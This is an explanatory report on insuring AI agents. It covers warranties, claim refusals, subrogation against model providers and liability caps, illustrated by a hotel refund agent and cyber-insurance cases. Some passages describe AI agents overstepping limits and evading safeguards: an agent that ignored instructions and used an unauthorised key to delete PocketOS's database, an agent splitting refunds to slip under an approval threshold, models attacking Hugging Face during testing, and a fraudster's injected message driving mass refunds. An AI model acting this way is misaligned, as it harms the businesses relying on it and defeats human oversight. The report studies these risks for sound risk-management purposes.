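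Insurers almost never receive written findings. Lawyers usually brief them by phone, and one broker described lawyers who showed slides but forbade photographs of them. Insurers told Schwarcz and colleagues that these briefings were often too inaccurate or vague to improve their underwriting. They accepted this partly because they would also have to pay if a written report helped someone win a lawsuit against their customer, and partly because customers could leave an insurer that demanded a report. Insurers also contributed to the problem, since lawyers who got much of their work from insurers' approved lists were especially likely to insist that no report be written.

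The interviews can't establish how common these practices are, and they concerned cyberattacks, not faulty AI agents. But the same fear could weaken most of the loss control that Trout and colleagues propose. A quarterly test report listing an agent's known faults would help the developer repair them, but it would also help an injured guest prove that the developer knew about them. Lawyers already shape companies' routine risk assessments for this reason, according to the FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. Trout and colleagues want insurers and reinsurers to encourage or require a structured report before they settle a major claim. An insurer that did this alone could lose customers, so reinsurers may have to ask for these reports across the market.

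Privilege is also less useful for an agent's logs, because the software records them in the ordinary course of business, before a lawyer is involved. A company that fears lawsuits may keep fewer logs, since they could help a plaintiff. But Browne Jacobson expects gaps in logging, and known faults that show up in monitoring data, to become grounds for disputes over cover, so keeping fewer logs could lose the company its insurance.

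Schwarcz and colleagues propose changing the law so that companies no longer face this kind of choice after a cyberattack. Investigators' work would be confidential whether or not a lawyer hired them, and plaintiffs could not use later repairs as evidence of earlier negligence. In return, companies would have to disclose specified facts about the attack. A similar rule for AI incidents would let an insurer's engineers write down what they found and what the customer should fix.

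## Refusing claims when safety promises are broken

Inspections and quarterly tests cost an insurer money every year, but refusing a claim costs it nothing until a customer has a loss. An insurer may refuse to pay a company that dropped a safeguard it had promised to keep, which should give companies a reason to keep their safeguards. The insurer can refuse a claim because of a false statement in the application, a broken promise in the policy, or an exclusion. Legislators and courts have limited all three grounds, and the limits vary by country and, in the United States, by state.

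### False statements on the application

An insurer that finds a false statement in an application can ask a court to rescind the policy. In the United States, it generally has to prove that the statement was false and material, meaning that the truth would have changed its decision. Under New York's test, quoted by the law firm MSEK, a misstatement is material only if the insurer would have refused "to make such contract" had it known the facts.

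Insurers do not usually have to prove that the policyholder lied. New York courts have let them rescind policies over innocent mistakes, as Barclay Damon's *Policy Void for Innocent Material Misrepresentation in Application* (2008) explains. The mistake must matter to the risk the insurer accepted but need not be related to the claim, according to the broker Lockton in *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully*. If the hotel chain misdescribed who approves its refunds, it could lose its cover for an unrelated claim about a defamatory chatbot.

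In March 2022 the chief executive of International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, signed a form for the insurer Travelers stating that ICS required multi-factor authentication for email, remote access and administrators' access to its servers. Travelers issued a $1 million cyber policy in April. In May attackers broke into a server and installed ransomware, apparently the second such attack on ICS in two years, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2022). Travelers investigated and concluded that ICS had used multi-factor authentication only on its firewall.

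Travelers refunded the premium and sued in July. It asked the court to declare that it had "no duty to indemnify or defend ICS" for any loss, including the ransomware attack, according to the filing quoted in H-ISAC's hospital security newsletter, *Hacking Healthcare* (2022). ICS gave in within two months, agreeing with Travelers that the policy was "null and void, from its inception" and that each company would pay its own legal fees (Insurance Journal, 2022). No judge tested the evidence, so the case shows how much pressure an insurer can apply but not how a court would have ruled.

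Travelers said it discovered the problem only after the attack, when the safeguard could no longer help. The agreement also ended cover for "any person or entity", so a customer harmed by the attack could not have collected from the policy either.

British law is gentler on honest mistakes. Under the *Insurance Act 2015*, a business must give its insurer a fair presentation of the risk. If the business deliberately or recklessly fails to do so, the insurer can cancel the policy from its start and keep the premium. Otherwise, the remedy depends on what the insurer would have done given the right information. If it would have charged $40,000 instead of $30,000, it pays three quarters of each claim. If it would have refused to insure the business, it can still cancel the policy but has to return the premium.

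### Warranties, conditions and exclusions

A false statement in a company's insurance application concerns the facts at that time. To control what the company does afterwards, an insurer needs a promise in the policy, usually a warranty or a condition.

English courts once enforced warranties very strictly. In *De Hahn v Hartley* (1786), a shipowner had warranted that his vessel would sail from Liverpool with at least 50 crew. It left with 46 and picked up six more a few hours later in Anglesey. The enemy captured it months afterwards off Africa, and the insurer did not have to pay, though the initial crew shortage had nothing to do with the loss. Gurses (2018) describes the consequences of this strict approach as "draconian".

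Under the Insurance Act 2015, a breach of warranty suspends cover until the policyholder puts it right, whereas previously it ended the insurer's liability for good. The change is better for safety because a company that has dropped a safeguard can regain cover by restoring it. Under section 11, an insurer cannot rely on a broken term if the policyholder shows that the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred. That section does not apply to a term that defines the risk as a whole, and insurers can contract out of both protections with business customers if they do so clearly.

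American states set their own limits on when insurers can refuse claims. In New York, a breach of warranty defeats a claim only if it "materially increases the risk" of a loss that the policy covers, according to the text published by the State Senate. If a policy covers several kinds of loss, the policyholder keeps its cover for those unrelated to the warranty. Nebraska requires more of insurers, because the breach must have existed at the time of the loss and contributed to it.

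If the policyholder breaks a condition precedent, which it must meet before the insurer has to pay, the insurer can refuse the claim while the rest of the policy stays in force. If it breaks an ordinary condition, the insurer can only seek damages, which the law firm Pinsent Masons considers of little use because the insurer rarely suffers much loss. The firm adds that calling every term a condition precedent will not make it one.

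Some conditions apply after a loss, such as duties to tell the insurer promptly, help its investigators and preserve evidence. New York's limit on warranties does not apply to these duties, according to the text in FindLaw's *Warranty defined; effect of breach*. But many American states require an insurer to show that late notice harmed it, although courts tend to enforce notice deadlines more strictly when a policy covers only claims reported during its term.

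Finally, an exclusion can remove cover for losses that result from a failure to maintain safeguards. The insurer normally has to prove that the exclusion applies, and the policyholder loses cover only for that claim. If the wording has two reasonable meanings, courts generally choose the one that favours the policyholder, because the insurer wrote the policy.

### Columbia Casualty v. Cottage Health

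An insurer can use several of these tools at once, as Columbia Casualty did in a dispute with Cottage Health, a hospital group in southern California. In late 2013 the medical records of about 32,500 Cottage patients were open to anyone on the internet. The patients sued, and Cottage agreed to settle for $4.125 million. Columbia, which had sold Cottage a cyber policy, paid this and more than $1 million in legal and other costs, but reserved the right to reclaim the money.

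When it applied for insurance, Cottage stated in a "Risk Control Self Assessment" that it replaced factory settings, installed security updates within 30 days and could detect unauthorised access. Columbia Casualty's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment, Rescission and Reimbursement of Defense and Settlement Payments* (2016) alleges that, since being installed, a server had kept a factory setting that allowed anonymous access. It also alleges that some software was too old to receive updates and that Cottage had no vulnerability scanner.

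Columbia argued that the answers were false and that it could therefore rescind the policy. It also argued that Cottage had broken a warranty to maintain every control named in its application. The policy made maintaining those controls a condition precedent to cover. Finally, Columbia relied on an exclusion for any failure to "continuously implement" them.

Read literally, the exclusion removed much of the cover Cottage had bought. Most data breaches involve some lapse in security, and companies buy cyber insurance partly because their staff make mistakes. However, the exclusion did not apply if an employee bypassed a control negligently, or deliberately but without the company's permission. A healthcare clause also allowed Cottage to replace a control with one at least as effective.

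Columbia first sued in May 2015. The court dismissed the case that July because the policy required the parties to try mediation or arbitration first, without deciding whether the exclusion was acceptable (Business Insurance, 2015). Mediation failed in February 2016 and Columbia sued again, this time also seeking rescission. Cottage brought its own case in a state court, and a federal judge paused Columbia's. In September 2017 Columbia was still appealing the pause (Mealey's, 2017). There seems to be no published ruling on whether the exclusion was enforceable.

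Because there are still few AI claims, these cyber cases are a better guide than AI policies. Leung and colleagues note that the wording of AI contracts is generally not public. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many AI policies contain safety conditions, or how strict those conditions are.

### A refund agent without approvals

Suppose the hotel chain states in its January application that a person approves every refund above $500, and warrants in the policy that this will continue. In June a manager switches off the approvals to clear a backlog. Ten days later, a fraudster's message makes the agent send 300 refunds of $4,000 each to strangers. The loss is $1.2 million, of which the insurer would normally pay $1.1 million.

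The insurer probably can't rescind the policy, because the chain's statement was true in January. New York law defines a representation as a statement of "past or present fact", according to Justia's *Representations by the Insured* (2021). If the chain gave the same answer at renewal with the approvals still off, the insurer could try to rescind the new policy.

The warranty gives the insurer a much stronger case, because a person reviewing the refunds would probably have stopped them. But if the fraudster had instead taken about the same amount in 2,400 refunds of $499, the safeguard would not have required approval for any of them.

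| Law | 300 refunds of $4,000 | 2,400 refunds of $499 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The insurer can refuse, because the breach had suspended cover | The insurer pays if the chain shows that the missing approvals could not have increased the risk of this loss |
| New York | The insurer can refuse, because the breach materially increased the risk | The insurer may still be able to refuse, because the test concerns the risk covered and not the cause of this loss |
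| Nebraska | The insurer can refuse, because the breach contributed to the loss | The insurer probably pays, because the approvals did not apply to these refunds |

Even in the United Kingdom, the chain might lose the $499 case. The insurer could argue that staff reviewing large refunds all day would have noticed a flood of small ones. Under section 11, the chain would have to show that such reviews could not have made a difference.

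An exclusion like Columbia's would raise the separate issue of who switched the approvals off. The exception for unauthorised circumvention might save the claim if the manager acted without permission, but not if the chain's directors had approved the change. The chain could also say that it had replaced the approvals with an automated fraud check, and the parties would then argue about whether the check was at least as effective as the approvals.

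Columbia's exceptions concern what people do, so they do not clearly cover a safeguard that the agent itself evades. An agent might learn to split a $4,000 refund into eight payments of $500 to stay within the approval threshold. The chain could argue that it had kept its promise because it had left approvals on. An employee might also approve 300 refunds with one click. If the policy does not define "approves", a court may well count that click as approval. Trout and colleagues want bodies such as the Lloyd's Market Association to publish standard wording for AI definitions and exclusions, which would leave less room for these arguments.

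### The records that decide the claim

An adjuster would need to reconstruct which safeguards were in place on the day of the loss, since they may have changed by the time the claim arrives.

| Record | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| Signed application and the evidence behind it | Whether a person was approving large refunds in January |
| History of changes to the agent's settings | When the approvals stopped, and whose account stopped them |
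| Emails and change requests | Whether the manager had permission |
| Approval records | Whether staff reviewed each refund or approved hundreds within seconds |
| Agent's log of messages and payments | What triggered the refunds, and whether each one was above $500 |
| Supplier's update history | Whether an update reset the approvals without the chain's knowledge, or introduced a model fault that the policy excludes |
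| First internal alarm and notice to the insurer | Whether the chain met its duties after the loss |

The settings history and the payment log matter most because together they show whether the approvals were off at the time and whether they would have applied to the refunds. An ordinary record of conversations with guests would not show either of these things.

If these records are missing, the result may depend on which side has the burden of proof. The insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, so a gap in the logs can help the chain. Under section 11, the chain has to show that its breach was irrelevant, so the same gap can make it lose the claim. An insurer can protect itself by requiring the chain to keep logs for a fixed period as a condition of cover. Many of the logs may be on the application developer's computers, so the chain would then need a contract with the developer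 that gives it access to them.

Someone at the insurer also has to understand the logs. An adjuster who can't tell a changed setting from a changed model could refuse a valid claim or pay an invalid one. Trout and colleagues recommend training claims adjusters in AI, which would help.

### Whether the threat of refusal deters

In the earlier example, approvals cost the hotel chain $20,000 a year and cut its expected claims by $50,000. Suppose switching them off raises the yearly chance of a $1 million claim from 1 per cent to 6 per cent. If the insurer always pays, the chain saves $20,000 a year and, leaving aside its retention, loses nothing. If the insurer always refuses, the chain expects to bear $60,000 a year in claims. The threat of refusal therefore offsets the $20,000 saving if the chain believes the insurer would refuse at least one such claim in three.

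This assumes that whoever switches off the approvals is thinking about the policy. The chief executive of ICS signed its security form, but chief executives rarely change software settings. The hotel manager may never have seen the policy, and may have a target for how quickly guests receive their refunds. The insurer could ask for a warning on the settings screen that turning off approvals may suspend the chain's cover. This would cost very little, and the manager would see it before making the change.

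Publicity may also have some effect. After Travelers sued ICS, law firms and brokers told their clients to check their application forms, and H-ISAC passed the warning on to hospitals. Lockton reported that cyber insurers were increasingly citing incorrect answers as a reason not to pay. But much of this advice was about describing safeguards accurately, which a company can do by admitting that it lacks one. That improves safety only if the underwriter then asks for the safeguard or charges more.

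An insurer that relies on refusing claims can also become less careful. If Travelers had checked ICS's servers in March, it could have declined to cover the company or told it to fix them, and the attack might have failed. An insurer that expects to rescind the policy later has less reason to pay for that check. Dark Reading's *Cyber Insurers Clamp Down on Clients' Self-Attestation of Security Controls* suggested that the case could change how underwriters treat applicants' own statements about their security.

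Strictly refusing claims over broken safety promises makes insurance less valuable to careful companies as well. Large companies change their software constantly, and even a well-run one may have a safeguard off for a few hours. If it fears that the insurer will refuse a claim over any lapse, it will pay less for the cover or hide lapses that the insurer could have helped to fix.

The deterrent is weakest for judgment-proof companies, which have too little money to pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a start-up with $300,000 in the bank sells an agent that causes $5 million of damage. If its insurer refuses the claim, the start-up can lose no more than the $300,000, although its founders would also lose their business. The people it harmed would go without at least $4.7 million. In the Cottage case, Columbia paid the patients' settlement fund first and then tried to get its money back, so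 the fund did not have to wait for the dispute to end. According to Columbia, Cottage's computer contractor, which the patients had also sued, had neither the assets nor the insurance to contribute.

British motor insurers generally must pay people whom a driver injures even if the driver broke the terms of the policy, and can then try to recover the money from the driver. Under the same rule for AI liability, a start-up that broke a promise to keep a safeguard on would owe its insurer for the claims, but its victims would be paid even if it could not repay the insurer. The insurer would bear that loss, so it would have a reason to check that the safeguard was on before anything went wrong.

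## Recovering insured losses from the model's developer

An insurer can use subrogation to sue a company that has never been its customer. Subrogation could therefore put pressure on frontier developers even though they buy little insurance. But model providers' contracts block most subrogation claims.

Suppose a faulty dishwasher starts a fire that does $200,000 of damage to a restaurant. The restaurant's insurer pays for the repairs, takes over the restaurant's right to sue the manufacturer, and can keep what it wins, up to the amount it paid. The insurer gets only the restaurant's rights, so if the restaurant ignored a recall notice, the manufacturer can use that against the insurer too. This process, called subrogation, stops the restaurant from collecting twice and puts the cost on the company that made the mistake. Cyber insurers are using it more aggressively as their losses grow,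 according to the law firm HeplerBroom's *Cyber Insurance Subrogation Claims*.

### What the provider's contract leaves

An AI insurer usually takes over rights under a contract that the model provider wrote. In Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, each side's liability is "limited to Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 months". The cap applies to claims for negligence and strict product liability as well as breach of contract. The terms also exclude liability for indirect losses, including lost profits and lost data.

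A disclaimer can leave an insurer with no claim at all, whereas a cap only limits how much it can recover. Anthropic supplies its models "as is", does not promise that their output is "accurate, complete or error-free", and makes the customer responsible for checking it. In its May 2025 services agreement, OpenAI promised that its services would materially match their documentation, but not that output would be accurate. If the hotel chain's refund agent invents a cancellation rule, an insurer would struggle to identify a promise that the model provider broke.

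Both companies also require arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a court. Anthropic's customers give up the right to join a class action, so if one faulty update harmed 50 customers, their insurers might have to bring 50 separate cases. Arbitration awards are often confidential and do not bind later arbitrators, so a win for one insurer would do little to help the next.

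Some contracts go further and include a waiver of subrogation, in which the customer agrees that its insurer will not pursue the supplier. HeplerBroom also warns about releases and shortened deadlines for suing. A customer that signs such terms without telling its insurer may put its cover at risk.

OpenAI's liability cap does not apply to gross negligence (extreme carelessness) or wilful misconduct. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, the version in force since January 2026 keeps these exceptions. Anthropic's only exception is for its promises to cover certain lawsuits against customers, though its cap applies only as far as the law allows.

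### A $5 million loss

Suppose the application developer that built the refund agent pays its model provider $200,000 a year. After a model update, the agent deletes bookings at dozens of hotels, and the developer's insurer pays $5 million to settle the hotels' claims. An arbitrator finds the model provider 40 per cent at fault and the developer, which had no safeguard against mass deletion, 60 per cent at fault.

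The provider's share of the loss is $2 million, but the cap reduces this to $200,000, so the insurer recovers 4 per cent of what it paid and bears the other $4.8 million. It would recover less if the arbitrator treated the hotels' claims as an indirect loss. Lawyers and technical experts might cost it $150,000, leaving $50,000 of the $200,000. If the developer had also paid a $100,000 retention, many American states would let the developer recover that first, unless the policy says otherwise. The insurer would then lose money by bringing the case.

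If $500,000 of extra testing would have prevented the fault, it would have been worthwhile for a provider that expected to pay $2 million, but not for one that expected to pay $200,000. The cap applies to each customer separately, so a fault that affected 50 such customers could still cost the provider $10 million. But under these terms, its total liability to customers could not exceed about a year's revenue from them, however much damage the model did.

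If the insurer thinks it has a 20 per cent chance of proving gross negligence, the gross negligence exception adds $360,000 to the expected value of its claim (20 per cent of the other $1.8 million), which might cover its legal fees. The exception gives a provider a reason to avoid extreme carelessness, such as releasing an update after its own tests had found the fault, but little reason to avoid ordinary mistakes.

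### Proving which company was at fault

An insurer would struggle to show how much of a loss was the model's fault. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its live database and backups in April 2026 when a coding agent deleted them in nine seconds, according to its founder. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim*, trace the failure through several companies. The agent came from Cursor and reportedly ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It ignored instructions not to touch the live system and used an access key that PocketOS had created for another purpose. Railway, the infrastructure provider, stored the backups where the same command could delete them. An insurer that paid PocketOS could blame Cursor, Anthropic or Railway, and each of them could blame the other two or PocketOS.

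Trout and colleagues suggest that an investigator could tell a fault in the model from a fault in the product built on it by running the same prompts on the model without the application developer's software. If the model makes the same mistake, the provider looks more responsible. The investigator could also check whether the developer's own training data was inaccurate, whether its software gave the model the wrong documents, and whether its instructions pushed the model towards a bad answer. Trout and colleagues expect few claims to be large enough to justify this work.

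The rerun may also be impossible if the provider has withdrawn the model or changed its safety filters. Leung and colleagues recommend that customers negotiate a right to the provider's records after an incident, including the exact version of the model. They expect insurers to charge more or be less willing to offer cover when a contract lacks this right. Underwriters would then examine the chance of recovery before binding. A large bank may be able to negotiate better terms, but a hotel chain that accepts the provider's standard terms online probably can't.

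### Suing without a contract

The hotel chain bought its agent from the application developer, so it has no contract with the model provider. In much of American law, the economic-loss rule prevents the chain's insurer from avoiding the cap by suing the provider directly for negligence. Under this rule, a person who suffers only a financial loss, without injury or damage to other property, usually has to rely on a contract. Wrongly paid refunds are a purely financial loss, unlike the restaurant fire, which damaged the building and so allows the restaurant's insurer to sue the dishwasher manufacturer.

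Claims Journal (2026) compares two similar data breach cases that courts recently decided. In one, the medical company Zoll bought email services from Fusion, which used archiving technology from Barracuda. After a breach at Barracuda exposed the health information of Zoll's customers, Fusion's insurer, Axis, pursued Barracuda using claims from both Zoll and Fusion.

In November 2025 a federal appeals court rejected them all. Zoll had no contract with Barracuda, which the court described as at best an "independent contractor's independent contractor". Fusion had a contract, but its customer agreements lacked a required clause limiting Barracuda's liability. The hotel chain is in Zoll's position, and the application developer is in Fusion's. Anthropic requires its customers to warn users not to rely on factual claims without checking them, and it could try to use a missing warning as a defense,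 as Barracuda did with the missing clause.

The insurer Travelers did better against Blackbaud, which hosted donor records for non-profit organisations. After a ransomware attack, Blackbaud gave its customers a "toolkit" for investigating the breach themselves. The customers hired their own experts, and their insurers covered the cost and then sued Blackbaud. In February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed the insurers to proceed with their claims together because the customers had contracts with Blackbaud. The court did not decide whether Blackbaud owed the money.

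An insurer that pays a claim doesn't necessarily gain a right to recover the money, even from a software company with an obvious connection to the loss. In July 2026, a New York federal court ruled that an insurer had no enforceable subrogation rights against a maker of vehicle valuation software over a $2.5 million payment (Patti, 2026, *Software Co. Freed From Insurer's $2.5M Indemnity Dispute*).

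### Copyright claims and injured outsiders

Providers accept much more responsibility for copyright claims. Anthropic promises to defend paying customers if a third party claims that the model's output infringes its intellectual property, and to pay the resulting judgment. The 12-month cap does not apply. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make a similar promise to customers that use its models in their own products. If an insurer paid $5 million for a copyright claim over text that an agent wrote, it might recover the full amount.

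The insurer has to involve Anthropic early, because Anthropic controls the defence and pays only for settlements it has approved. The indemnity also excludes claims caused by the customer's own data or by combining the output with other companies' technology, which application developers do constantly. Subject to those limits, the contracts give frontier developers a strong financial reason to avoid copyright infringement and a much weaker one to stop an agent from deleting a database.

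A person who never agreed to the provider's terms isn't bound by its liability cap. If an agent that controls the hotel's swimming pool adds too much chlorine and injures a guest, she could sue the model provider for her injury, and the economic-loss rule would not stop her. A health insurer that paid for her treatment could take over that part of her claim, but the hotel's liability insurer would have to contend with the hotel's contracts.

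American courts are still deciding when AI software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleged that a chatbot was responsible for her son's suicide. The court allowed her product liability claims to proceed because they concerned design defects, such as the lack of age checks, according to Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*. That ruling is more useful to an insurer recovering losses from a physical injury than from a mistaken refund.

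A provider that pays a claim may be able to pass the cost to its customer. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement required customers to reimburse it, without any cap, for third-party claims related to the applications they built. If the guest's insurer recovered $300,000 from OpenAI, OpenAI could ask the application developer for that amount, although a court might not enforce the clause if OpenAI's own negligence was to blame. The developer may not be able to pay. The law firm Honigman warns that a technology supplier may have no insurance covering its promise to pay for somebody else's losses.

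### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes some of these claims easier. It treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A manufacturer can't use a contract to limit its liability to that person. The directive also expressly allows claims by anyone who has taken over the injured person's rights, including insurers.

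Suppose the swimming pool accident happened in the EU and the guest's health insurer paid €100,000 for her treatment. If the model was a defective component of the pool software, the insurer could claim the full €100,000 from the model provider, even if the hotel's poor maintenance also contributed to the accident. The provider would then have to seek a contribution from the hotel under national law. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume the product was defective if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or its link to the harm when technical complexity makes either one excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. These rules would help an insurer that can't inspect the model's inner workings.

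The directive gives AI insurers little help in recovering most of the losses they expect to pay. Only natural persons, or others acting on their rights, can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data. The directive excludes property used only for business and data used for professional purposes. It also does not cover purely financial loss, so an insurer could not use it to recover the hotel chain's wrongly paid refunds or the application developer's $5 million settlement.

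Each member state must write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026, and models placed on the market before then remain under the older rules. An insurer would sue under that national law. If a country misses the deadline, the insurer generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. National contract and negligence law will continue to govern business losses.

### Lawsuits by late 2026

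As of November 2026, no insurer seems to have publicly filed a subrogation claim against a frontier developer. Arbitration could hide some cases, but the low caps and the small number of AI claims are probably better explanations.

The insurer Nippon Life has sued OpenAI over its own losses. It had settled a dispute with a policyholder over disability benefits in 2024. According to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Alleges AI Chatbot Engages In Unauthorized Practice Of Law*, she later asked ChatGPT for advice and used it to help make 58 court filings against the settlement, some allegedly citing cases that did not exist. Nippon Life wants OpenAI to pay for the trouble this caused. Because it is not suing on a policyholder's behalf, it is not bound by a customer's contract with OpenAI.

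In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, the software failure most like a faulty model update. Delta Air Lines said it lost about $500 million and sued. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that its contract capped any liability in the single-digit millions. In 2025 a Georgia judge allowed Delta to pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, to which the cap might not apply. Delta brought this case itself, and no insurer's recovery from CrowdStrike seems to be public. An insurer that paid one of CrowdStrike's other customers would face the same argument over the cap.

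Victims of an AI agent's attack may have a clearer route. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its models' attacks on Hugging Face and other companies, accusing it of developing a dangerous product (Novak Jones, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Models' Attacks on Hugging Face, Other Companies*). The plaintiff is a state, but an insurer that paid one of the victims could make similar allegations. OpenAI could not rely on its customer cap unless the victim had agreed to terms that covered the attack. The insurer would still have to show that the law gives the victim a claim for its losses, including purely financial ones.

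## Whether pressure on deployers reaches frontier developers

Insurers can rarely recover a loss from a frontier developer, so most of their influence on these companies has to come through the companies' customers. Deployers and application developers buy most AI insurance. Their insurers could charge lower premiums for using some models than others, tell policyholders what to demand from suppliers, collect usage data from model providers or publish ratings of models. Insurers also sell some policies directly to frontier developers.

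This pressure might change the safeguards around a model already on sale, such as content filters, logs and notice of updates. It might also change how frontier developers train and test their models and when they release them. Better logs and filters would help the hotel chain with its refund agent, but they would not have helped Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents attacked it during OpenAI's own testing, when no deployer's insurer could have set conditions.

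### Model faults that the insurer does not cover

An insurer that excludes failures at the model provider, as Trout and colleagues advise, has no financial reason to care how safe the model is. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who contributed to their paper, has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. He worries instead about a fault in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once.

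Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 application developers. It expects each to cause $10,000 of claims a year through its own mistakes and $5,000 through faults in the model. A model with half as many faults would save the insurer $2.5 million a year, which could pay for comparing models and for a discount on the better one. If the insurer excludes model faults, it saves nothing when developers use a better model. The developers then bear the losses from model faults and have more reason to choose a careful provider, but each has only $5,000 a year at stake and can't afford the comparison.

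A narrower exclusion, limited to faults that affect many customers at once, would preserve more of the pressure on developers. The insurer would still pay for scattered invented answers, so it would still prefer models that produce fewer of them. But it would have no stake in how carefully the provider tests an update before sending it to everyone.

### Choosing a model to lower the premium

Testudo already takes the model's provider into account when it quotes. Suppose it or another insurer offers the application developer 20 per cent off a $25,000 premium for using a safer model. The developer would save $5,000. It pays its model provider $200,000 a year, so switching to a rival that charges 3 per cent less would save it $6,000. Changing models also means rewriting the agent's instructions and repeating its tests. The discount might settle a choice between two similar models, but it probably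 wouldn't persuade a developer to leave a model that works well.

Losing one application developer would barely affect the provider's revenue. Three providers account for more than 80 per cent of deployments, and Anthropic had $35 billion of revenue in the twelve months to September 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If all 1,000 application developers in the example each spent $200,000 a year with Anthropic and left together, it would lose $200 million a year, or about 0.6 per cent of that revenue.

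Some customers do have bargaining power. In its IPO filing, Anthropic warned that it depends on a "limited number of customers", according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. But very large companies can often pay for their own losses. Google and Microsoft already insure themselves through captives (Trout 2026, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*). The customers best placed to make demands of a frontier developer are therefore likely to need AI insurers least.

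An insurer may not want all its policyholders to use the safest model. Suppose 300 of its 1,000 policyholders use each of the three main providers and 100 use others. If a discount moves 600 more to the safest provider, a fault there affects 900 policyholders instead of 300. The insurer has to weigh that larger number against the lower fault rate, and may offer a smaller discount or none.

Policies that cover only a named model give insurers more control, because the application developer would have to ask before moving to a new version or risk losing its cover. Anthropic's Opus models went from version 4.7 to 5.5 during 2026, so a twelve-month policy might need several amendments. If many insurers were slow to approve a poorly tested model, its sales would be delayed, and the frontier developer would have a reason to test it better before release. However, Bloomberg Law advises buyers to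 check whether a policy covers more capable systems they might adopt during its term. Buyers who follow this advice will probably ask for upgrades to be covered automatically, and an insurer that agrees gives up its chance to object to a new model.

### What customers can demand from a provider

An insurer can also tell its policyholders to get things like update notices or incident records from their provider. Underwriters now ask AI companies for model cards and evaluation results, according to Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026). A model card is a developer's own description of a model, its tests and its limits. If underwriters refused applications with model cards that lacked detail, frontier developers would have a reason to test more and publish the results.

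For now the risk seems to fall on the applicant. An interview with the insurance lawyer David Halbreich discusses how an applicant's answers about governance can become warranties that an insurer uses to deny a claim. An application developer that submits its provider's model card could be held responsible for statements it did not write and cannot check.

AIUC-1 probably does little to change this. It certifies agents, so its requirements apply to the company that submits the agent and do not appear to extend to the company that trained the model. Suppose the refund agent fails a quarterly test because the model invents cancellation rules. The application developer can add a check that compares each answer with the hotel chain's written policy. That is much quicker than persuading the provider to retrain the model, and it may be enough to pass the next test. This helps the hotel chain's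 guests, but the model is unchanged, so every other company that uses it still has the problem.

Market concentration could help insurers if they acted together, since they would have only three main providers to persuade. Providers might also sell more if their customers could get cover easily. Trout and colleagues cite surveys in which about 60 per cent of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI over concerns about errors, and more than 90 per cent wanted insurance designed for it. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the paper, which suggests some interest, although they were not speaking for their employers. But providers have not needed insurers' approval to grow. Business spending on the most capable AI rose by more than 300 per cent in 2025, when few companies had this insurance.

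There seems to be no public case of an insurer's demand changing a frontier developer's model. The closest precedent is from 2023, when Microsoft promised to cover its Copilot customers against copyright claims and rivals soon did the same. Providers were evidently willing to change their terms when buyers worried about lawsuits. But that pressure came from customers rather than insurers, and it led to financial protection rather than changes to the models.

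### Usage data and public ratings

The usage data that Trout and colleagues want from model providers is mostly about the customer. An insurer that wants this data is asking the provider for a favour, so it is poorly placed to criticise the provider's own work.

Providers might still improve their products to supply the records insurers need. An insurer can't check a customer's filter settings unless the provider records them, and customers could use the same records to catch their own mistakes. Cyber insurers already check customers' security through cloud companies, but Trout's account of these partnerships contains no example of an insurer changing how a cloud company ran its own systems.

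Ratings could put pressure on frontier developers without anyone's co-operation, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crash tests do with carmakers. Benchmarks leave out the product built on a model, which helps when comparing frontier developers. The similar body that Trout and colleagues propose for AI could give every leading model documents containing the same 1,000 hidden malicious instructions and publish how often each model obeyed. A developer that wanted a better score would have to change its training or the defences built into its model. The testers would need to keep the instructions secret and replace them often, or developers would train their models on the test.

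Published safety ratings paid for by insurers seem the most likely form of outside pressure to affect training, but they would not work quickly or be sufficient on their own. Trout notes that car insurers also lobbied for laws requiring airbags. Buyers would learn little from a published score about whether a developer keeps its unreleased models under control. And insurers that exclude model failures from their policies would save little money by paying for the ratings.

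### What is known of OpenAI's and Anthropic's cover

The public figures for OpenAI's insurance come from a single Financial Times article of October 2025, which relied on unnamed sources. Carrier Management (2025), The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* and Briefly's *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* all repeat that article's figures, and no newer ones seem to be public. Anthropic's position is clearer because the company had to describe it in its Form S-1 registration statement, filed on 26 October 2026. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead* gives the payments recorded in the filing, and Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not cover the whole book settlement.

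| Company | What it has done or considered | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks | Unnamed people familiar with the policy; another unnamed person said the figure was significantly lower |
| OpenAI | Considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims | Two unnamed people |
| OpenAI | Discussed setting up a captive | One unnamed person |
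| Anthropic | Paid $300 million of its copyright settlement in 2025 and had $1.2 billion recorded as a liability in June 2026 | Anthropic's filing |
| Anthropic | Received less from insurance than the settlement cost | Anthropic's filing |

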